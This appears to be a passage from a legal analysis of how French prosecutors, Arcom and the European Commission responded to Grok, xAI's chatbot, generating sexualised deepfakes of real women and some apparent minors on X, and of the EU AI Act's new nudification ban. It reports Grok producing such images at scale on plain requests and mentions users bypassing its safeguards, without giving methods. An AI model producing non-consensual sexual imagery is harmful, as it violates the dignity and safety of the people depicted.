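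Besides fines of up to 6% of turnover (Article 74), the Commission can impose daily penalties to make X comply. National regulators can fine the companies they supervise up to the same limit. Before a final decision in the Grok case, the Commission could impose measures if X made no significant changes, or accept commitments from the company, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*. IT-Online, which published the Commission's announcement, reports that the Irish regulator is associated with the investigation.

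There is some dispute about how much of Grok the DSA covers. AI Forensics noted that Grok's separate website and mobile apps were outside the DSA, so a feature that X restricted could remain available there. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) distinguishes three variants of Grok and concludes that the chatbot is either part of X's service or a related system. On that view, X should have included the chatbot in its annual risk reports. None of the three reports so far mentioned Grok as a risk, and one rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

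### The EU ban on nudification tools

All these procedures start after someone has made the picture. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has also prohibited some of the tools that make such pictures. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added two practices to the prohibitions in Article 5. One is selling, launching or using an AI system that generates or alters realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The other concerns AI systems that produce child abuse material.

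A company that supplies such a system breaks the ban if it built the system for this purpose, as with a nudification app, unless the people shown have consented. A general image tool is also illegal if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such pictures from it without significant technical changes, and the company has no "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. These could include filters on requests and results, training the model to refuse, and a way to report misuse. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such pictures or make them sufficiently less likely. A single picture that gets past them would not prove a breach.

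Breaching the EU's ban on nudification tools can lead to heavy fines. JSS's *AI Act* (2026), an interview in a French legal journal, gives a maximum of €35 million, and for a large company the Act allows 7% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) accordingly calls it "a ban with teeth". The headline of Euronews' *L’UE interdit les outils de « nudification »* (2026) calls the ban a first step, and its limits support that description.

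For images of adults, the ban covers only intimate parts and explicit activity. The European Parliament and Council expressly left out realistic, partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts, so a tool that puts a colleague in a bikini is lawful under this provision. Article 226-8-1 might still apply to the person who shares the result, because its notion of "sexual character" is broader. Unlike the French bills, the ban also does not make it an offence to create a sexual deepfake. It forbids a "deployer" to use a system for this purpose, but the AI Act's definition of "deployer" excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional reasons. A man who uses an app at home to undress a colleague in a photo would therefore normally fall outside the ban, even if the company behind the app is breaking the law.

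Vergnolle questions whether adding provisions is better than vigorously enforcing the existing ones. This objection has some force for Grok inside X, where the DSA already required the company to assess and reduce the risk. It is weaker for small nudification apps, which don't have those duties, and for Grok's separate website and apps.

The Commission's AI Office, not a French authority, is responsible for enforcing the ban against Grok. The amended AI Act gives the office exclusive responsibility for AI built into a very large platform, and for systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Grok meets both conditions on X. Its separate website and apps meet the second, so the AI Office can also deal with the versions that AI Forensics described as outside the DSA. For the version inside X, the European Parliament and Council want the assessment to begin with the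 platform's DSA risk reports, but X's reports have so far not covered Grok.

National authorities remain responsible for the other cases, such as a small company that builds a nudification app on someone else's model. In France, Arcom's role still appears to be a proposal. A draft scheme by the DGCCRF and DGE (2025), the consumer protection and enterprise directorates, would have the DGCCRF and Arcom share supervision of the duty to label deepfakes. That duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The draft dates from September 2025, before the EU adopted the nudification ban, so it names no authority to enforce the ban. *EU AI Act Implementation*, an undated overview on AI-Regulation.com, described France as not yet having designated authorities and listed seventeen that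 "would be" appointed, including Arcom for seven areas of AI use.

The DGCCRF and Arcom would be the natural choice to oversee nudification apps, since the draft already assigns both of them to deepfakes and manipulative AI. Once France has formally appointed an authority, it will also be able to ask the AI Office to examine a system such as Grok, and the Office will have four months to say whether it will act.

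## The Grok referrals and what resulted

Grok is a chatbot made by Musk's AI company, xAI. X users can prompt it publicly by tagging its account in a post. In late December 2025, large numbers of them began tagging it under photos of women with requests such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok posted the altered picture in the same thread. A single request therefore created the fake and published it, often in front of the woman's own followers, whereas someone using a nudification app makes the fake in private and then decides whether to share it.

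Similar cases had surfaced as early as May 2025. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission requires X to keep all data on its artificial intelligence*, xAI introduced a "daring mode" that summer, and users soon began using it to make sexual images of people who had not consented, including some underage girls.

### How many images Grok made

AI Forensics collected about 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. More than half showed people in minimal clothing, and 2%, or about 400, showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. Not all of these 400 were sexual. About 30 showed "young or very young" women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes.

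The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh followed the Grok account for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour. This was around 84 times the output of the five largest deepfake websites combined.

The highest estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse. It sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X over 11 days, and estimated from the sample that about 3 million of the total were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The figure for children is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could make it a fifth too high or too low. Oh's rate would give about 1.8 million images over 11 days, but Oh measured a single day and used a different definition.

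These figures are not counts of victims or crimes. CCDH did not look at users' requests, so its 3 million images may include some of invented people or of users who asked for pictures of themselves. Many images showed people in bikinis or underwear, and a French court could find that some of these lack the "sexual character" required by Article 226-8-1. But if even one in ten images qualified under the article, Grok produced about as many sexual deepfakes in 11 days as the website CFake had gathered in nearly two decades.

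Grok's separate website and app produced more explicit material. AI Forensics examined about 800 items recovered from them and found that almost 10% showed photorealistic, very young-looking people in sexual activity.

### The French referrals

The first French referrals about these images date from 2 January 2026. A November 2025 referral to Arcom, sometimes confused with them, concerned Grok's Holocaust denial.

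| Date | Who | Addressee | Subject and legal basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 November 2025 (announced) | LDH and SOS Racisme, two human rights associations | Prosecutors, Pharos and Arcom | Holocaust denial; criminal complaint and report of X's moderation failures |
| 2 January 2026 | Ministers Roland Lescure, Anne Le Hénanff and Aurore Bergé | Public prosecutor and Pharos | Sexual and sexist images; Article 40 of the Code of Criminal Procedure |
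| 2 January 2026 | The same ministers | Arcom | X's possible breaches of the DSA |
| 2 January 2026 | Deputies Arthur Delaporte and Eric Bothorel | Paris prosecutor | Sexual deepfakes; no special basis needed |
| 13 January 2026 (announced) | Sarah El Haïry, commissioner for children | Prosecutors, Arcom and the EU | Grok's images; legal basis not made public |

In November 2025, Grok posted that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection. LDH and SOS Racisme announced a complaint about the post in *Contestation de crime contre l'humanité et négationnisme sur le réseau social X* (2025), which does not mention sexual images. No 2025 referral to Arcom about such images has come to light, although users had been making them for months.

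Article 40 requires public officials who learn of a crime through their work to report it to a prosecutor, but it doesn't oblige the prosecutor to bring charges. In a press release that Bitdefender quotes, the ministers called the content "manifestly illegal" and said they wanted it removed immediately. Pharos could demand immediate removal only for images of minors, and it is unclear how many pictures were removed as a result.

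According to Digital Policy Alert, the ministers' referral to Arcom dealt in particular with X's duty to prevent and reduce the risks of spreading illegal content. The Commission enforces that duty for X, so the ministers had asked Arcom about a matter it had no power to decide.

### Arcom and the European Commission

Arcom responded publicly on 15 January, warning X about its duty to handle reports and inviting victims to complain. The Commission had already confirmed on 8 January that it had ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. *EU Orders X to Preserve Data Amid Sexualised Deepfakes Furore* (Tsimitakis, 2026) links the order to a report on the images. Such an order preserves evidence without finding that X broke the law.

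The European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January to examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok's functions into its service in the EU (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The DSA requires a very large platform to assess a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The Commission can therefore find a breach without proving that any particular image was illegal. If X made no serious assessment before the launch, it would have difficulty explaining why.

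IT-Online reports that the Commission also announced that day that it was extending its December 2023 case to X's recommendation system and the planned switch to one based on Grok. The extension concerns which posts users see, not the undressing of women in photos.

X's €120 million fine of 5 December 2025 also came from the older case. Crowdfund Insider's *Grok Targeted by EU for Possible DSA Transgressions* (2026) explains that it was for breaches of transparency rules, although some French coverage describes it as a penalty for disinformation and hate speech. X's action plan, which the Commission accepted in July 2026, almost certainly follows from that fine. Under the DSA, a company submits such a plan after the Commission has found a breach, and the Commission had made no such finding about Grok.

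No decision on Grok appears to have been published by early December 2026, so the proceedings are probably still open. The DSA sets no deadline for them, and the first fine in the older case took two years.

### The criminal case in Paris

The French criminal investigation was already a year old when prosecutors extended it to the Grok images. On 12 January 2025, Bothorel and a senior official had each reported X to the Paris prosecutors. According to the Parquet de Paris (2025), both suspected that someone was using X's algorithm for foreign interference. Prosecutors brought in the gendarmerie that July and extended the investigation to the Holocaust denial in November.

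Prosecutors added the sexual deepfakes to their investigation into X on 2 January 2026, the day Delaporte and Bothorel wrote to them. *France: Prosecutors widen criminal investigation into X* (Durand, Herrero and Marzolf, 2026) reports that the prosecutor's office gave the maximum penalty as two years in prison and a €60,000 fine. That is the basic penalty. Deepfakes posted publicly on X should fall under the higher penalty for the online form of the offence, which is the form prosecutors later listed.

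On 3 February, gendarmes searched X's French offices with Europol present. Prosecutors asked Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to attend voluntary interviews on 20 April, and called X employees as witnesses. The Parquet de Paris (2026) said its approach was constructive and aimed to make X comply with French law. The interviews were meant to let the two managers explain themselves and set out any changes they planned.

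Neither of them came. The interviews were voluntary, as Petrequin (2026), in *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk*, had reported that day, and the prosecutors said the absences would not stop the investigation. On 6 May they opened a judicial investigation, which put independent investigating judges in charge. The Parquet de Paris (2026) listed nine suspected offences:

- complicity in possessing child abuse images, and distributing them as an organised group
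- publishing sexual deepfakes online without consent
- denying crimes against humanity with the help of Grok
- five offences concerning data and algorithms: extracting data fraudulently, tampering with a data system, collecting personal data unlawfully, failing to secure it, and breaching the secrecy of correspondence
- running an online platform to enable illegal transactions, as an organised group

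Unlawful data collection, failure to secure the data and breach of correspondence had not been on the February list. Sexual deepfakes are therefore a small part of a case that covers most of X's operations, and this may delay any ruling on them.

Prosecutors asked the judges to place five parties under formal investigation: Musk, Yaccarino, X Corp, xAI and their parent company X.AI Holdings Corp. The judges can do so only if serious or consistent evidence suggests that the party took part in the offence. If a suspect ignores a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). A warrant would not bring Musk to Paris, though, unless he travelled to a country willing to hand him over.

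By early December 2026, none of the five was publicly known to be under formal investigation. The latest sign of movement came on 28 August, when *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026) reported that Brousse, the head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was using a forthcoming book, *Cybercombattante*, to call for Musk to be placed under formal investigation. Her call suggests that the judges had not yet taken that step.

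Noude also reports that Brousse sent two alerts to US authorities on 17 March, one to the SEC, the stock market regulator. According to TPI Media Group, the prosecutors suspected that Musk had encouraged the row over deepfakes to inflate the value of his company. They passed this suspicion to the US, and it is not one of the nine offences in the Paris case.

X has denied wrongdoing throughout. In July 2025, before the deepfakes were part of the case, it called the investigation politically motivated and accused prosecutors of "distorting French law in order to serve a political agenda". It refused their requests for its recommendation algorithm and for data on users' posts. After the search, X called it "staged" and the allegations "baseless", while Musk spoke of a "political attack". *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) collects these replies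 and notes that much of the evidence about Grok is public, which makes it hard to defend calling the allegations "baseless".

Some facts support the charge of political motive. Bothorel, whose report helped start the case, belongs to President Macron's party, and ministers made some of the later referrals. French prosecutors also work under the justice minister, although the minister isn't allowed to give them instructions in individual cases. The prosecutor's book about her fight with a suspect gives his lawyers another argument. But none of this affects whether the images were illegal, and since May, judges who don't answer to the government have been responsible for the decisions.

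### Who answers for a picture that Grok makes

X's best legal protection is its status as a host, but the DSA protects hosts only for information that users provide. With Grok, the user provides a photo and a short request, xAI's model makes the picture, and an account run by Musk's companies posts it. It is hard to see how that picture counts as information the user provided.

X and xAI put the responsibility on users. In January, X said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. In July, xAI sued a user whom it accused of bypassing Grok's safeguards to make illegal images, as reported in Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026). According to the Developpez.com article *xAI d'Elon Musk, ne pouvant plus nier que Grok génère du contenu*, xAI wants to appear as the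 neutral supplier of a tool, so that only the user is liable.

That argument has some force when a user defeats a working safeguard. It is much weaker for the images of December and January, when a plain request was enough. AFP's *EU opens probe into Musk's Grok over sexual AI deepfakes* (2026) gives "remove her clothes" as an example. The comparison with photo-editing software also fails at the publication stage, because such software doesn't post the result under its maker's name.

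A host's protection depends on the activity, so X could be a host for a picture that a user saves and reposts, but not for the Grok account's original reply. A court therefore doesn't have to decide whether X as a whole is a host. *Les réseaux sociaux peuvent-ils encore prétendre être des « hébergeurs » ?* (Wery, 2026) raises the broader question of whether networks designed to hold visitors' attention can still be hosts at all, but prosecutors don't need to win that argument to pursue the Grok images.

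In August 2026, several French outlets reported that magistrates were considering treating X as a co-author of its users' offences, which could lead to heavier penalties or even a block in France. *La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X* (Godard, 2026) attributes the claim to other press reports and presents it as unconfirmed. The prosecutors' statements of February and May don't mention host status, so the reports are weak evidence of what the judges intend.

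Even if X loses its protection as a host, prosecutors have to prove a crime. Article 226-8-1 requires intent, and a company is criminally liable in France only for what its managers or representatives do on its behalf. The prosecutors' wording suggests they may accuse the companies themselves of publishing the deepfakes. For possession of child abuse images, they allege only complicity, meaning the companies knowingly helped someone else. The defence can reply that no manager chose or even saw the individual pictures.

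Timing may decide this, because X's managers can hardly say they did not know what Grok was doing after 2 January, when ministers and deputies publicly reported the images, and Grok went on producing them. On 14 January Musk said that he was not aware of any "naked underage images" from Grok, which does not cover images of adults, or of children in bikinis. Reuters' *French ministers report Grok's sex-related content on the X platform to prosecutors* (2026) reported that Grok itself had posted about "lapses in safeguards" on 2 January, but a chatbot's output proves little about what anyone at xAI knew. Yaccarino's position differs from Musk's because she left X in July 2025, five months before the wave of images.

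The fines for sexual deepfakes would be negligible for X. Under French law, the maximum fine for a company is five times that for an individual, or €375,000 for publishing them online. The organised distribution of child abuse images is a more serious offence, which carries up to ten years in prison for an individual. The Commission's case is the greater financial threat, because the DSA sets the maximum fine as a share of worldwide turnover.

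### What X changed, and under whose pressure

On 9 January, X stopped the Grok account from posting images in reply to users who did not pay for a subscription. Everyone could still make the same pictures with X's "Edit image" button or on Grok's website and app. Le Hénanff called the change "insufficient and hypocritical".

X announced a stronger measure on 14 January. Euronews' *X bans sexually explicit Grok deepfakes* (2026) reported that the measure would prevent all users, including paying ones, from using Grok to edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. xAI added that it would block users from generating images of people in skimpy clothing in places where this was illegal, but it did not name the places, so it is unknown whether France was one of them.

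Journalists soon found that, despite the new measure, some X users could still get such pictures, as could users of the separate website and app. On 26 January, a Commission official said X's changes had not removed the Commission's wider concerns (Rankin, 2026, *EU: Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X*). By 19 March, only paying subscribers could use the image generator on the website and app.

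In June, the magazine Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an elected American politician on Grok.com. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), which reported the findings in France, adds that guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating openly. The images show that xAI had not cleared its own website five months after promising restrictions. They don't prove that the January filters failed, because users may have made some of them earlier. They are also of limited use in the Commission's January case, which concerns Grok's functions inside X, not the separate website.

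The criminal case is the result most clearly linked to the French referrals. Prosecutors added the deepfakes to their investigation on the day the deputies wrote to them, and said in February that reports about Grok had led them to widen it. They might have acted without the referrals, since they were already investigating X and the images were public.

The link to the Commission's case is much weaker. The Commission had been investigating X since 2023, and it ordered the company to keep its documents before El Haïry announced her referral to the EU. It prepared the January proceedings with the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which was also in contact with it about Grok. There is no public sign that a file from Arcom prompted the proceedings.

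Other countries can claim at least as much credit as France for X's restrictions. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day. On 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of 10% of worldwide revenue and, in the worst cases, court orders to disrupt the service. California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January, the same day as X's stronger measure. xAI made its clearest concession to the Philippines, which lifted its block on 21 January after the company committed to removing certain tools.
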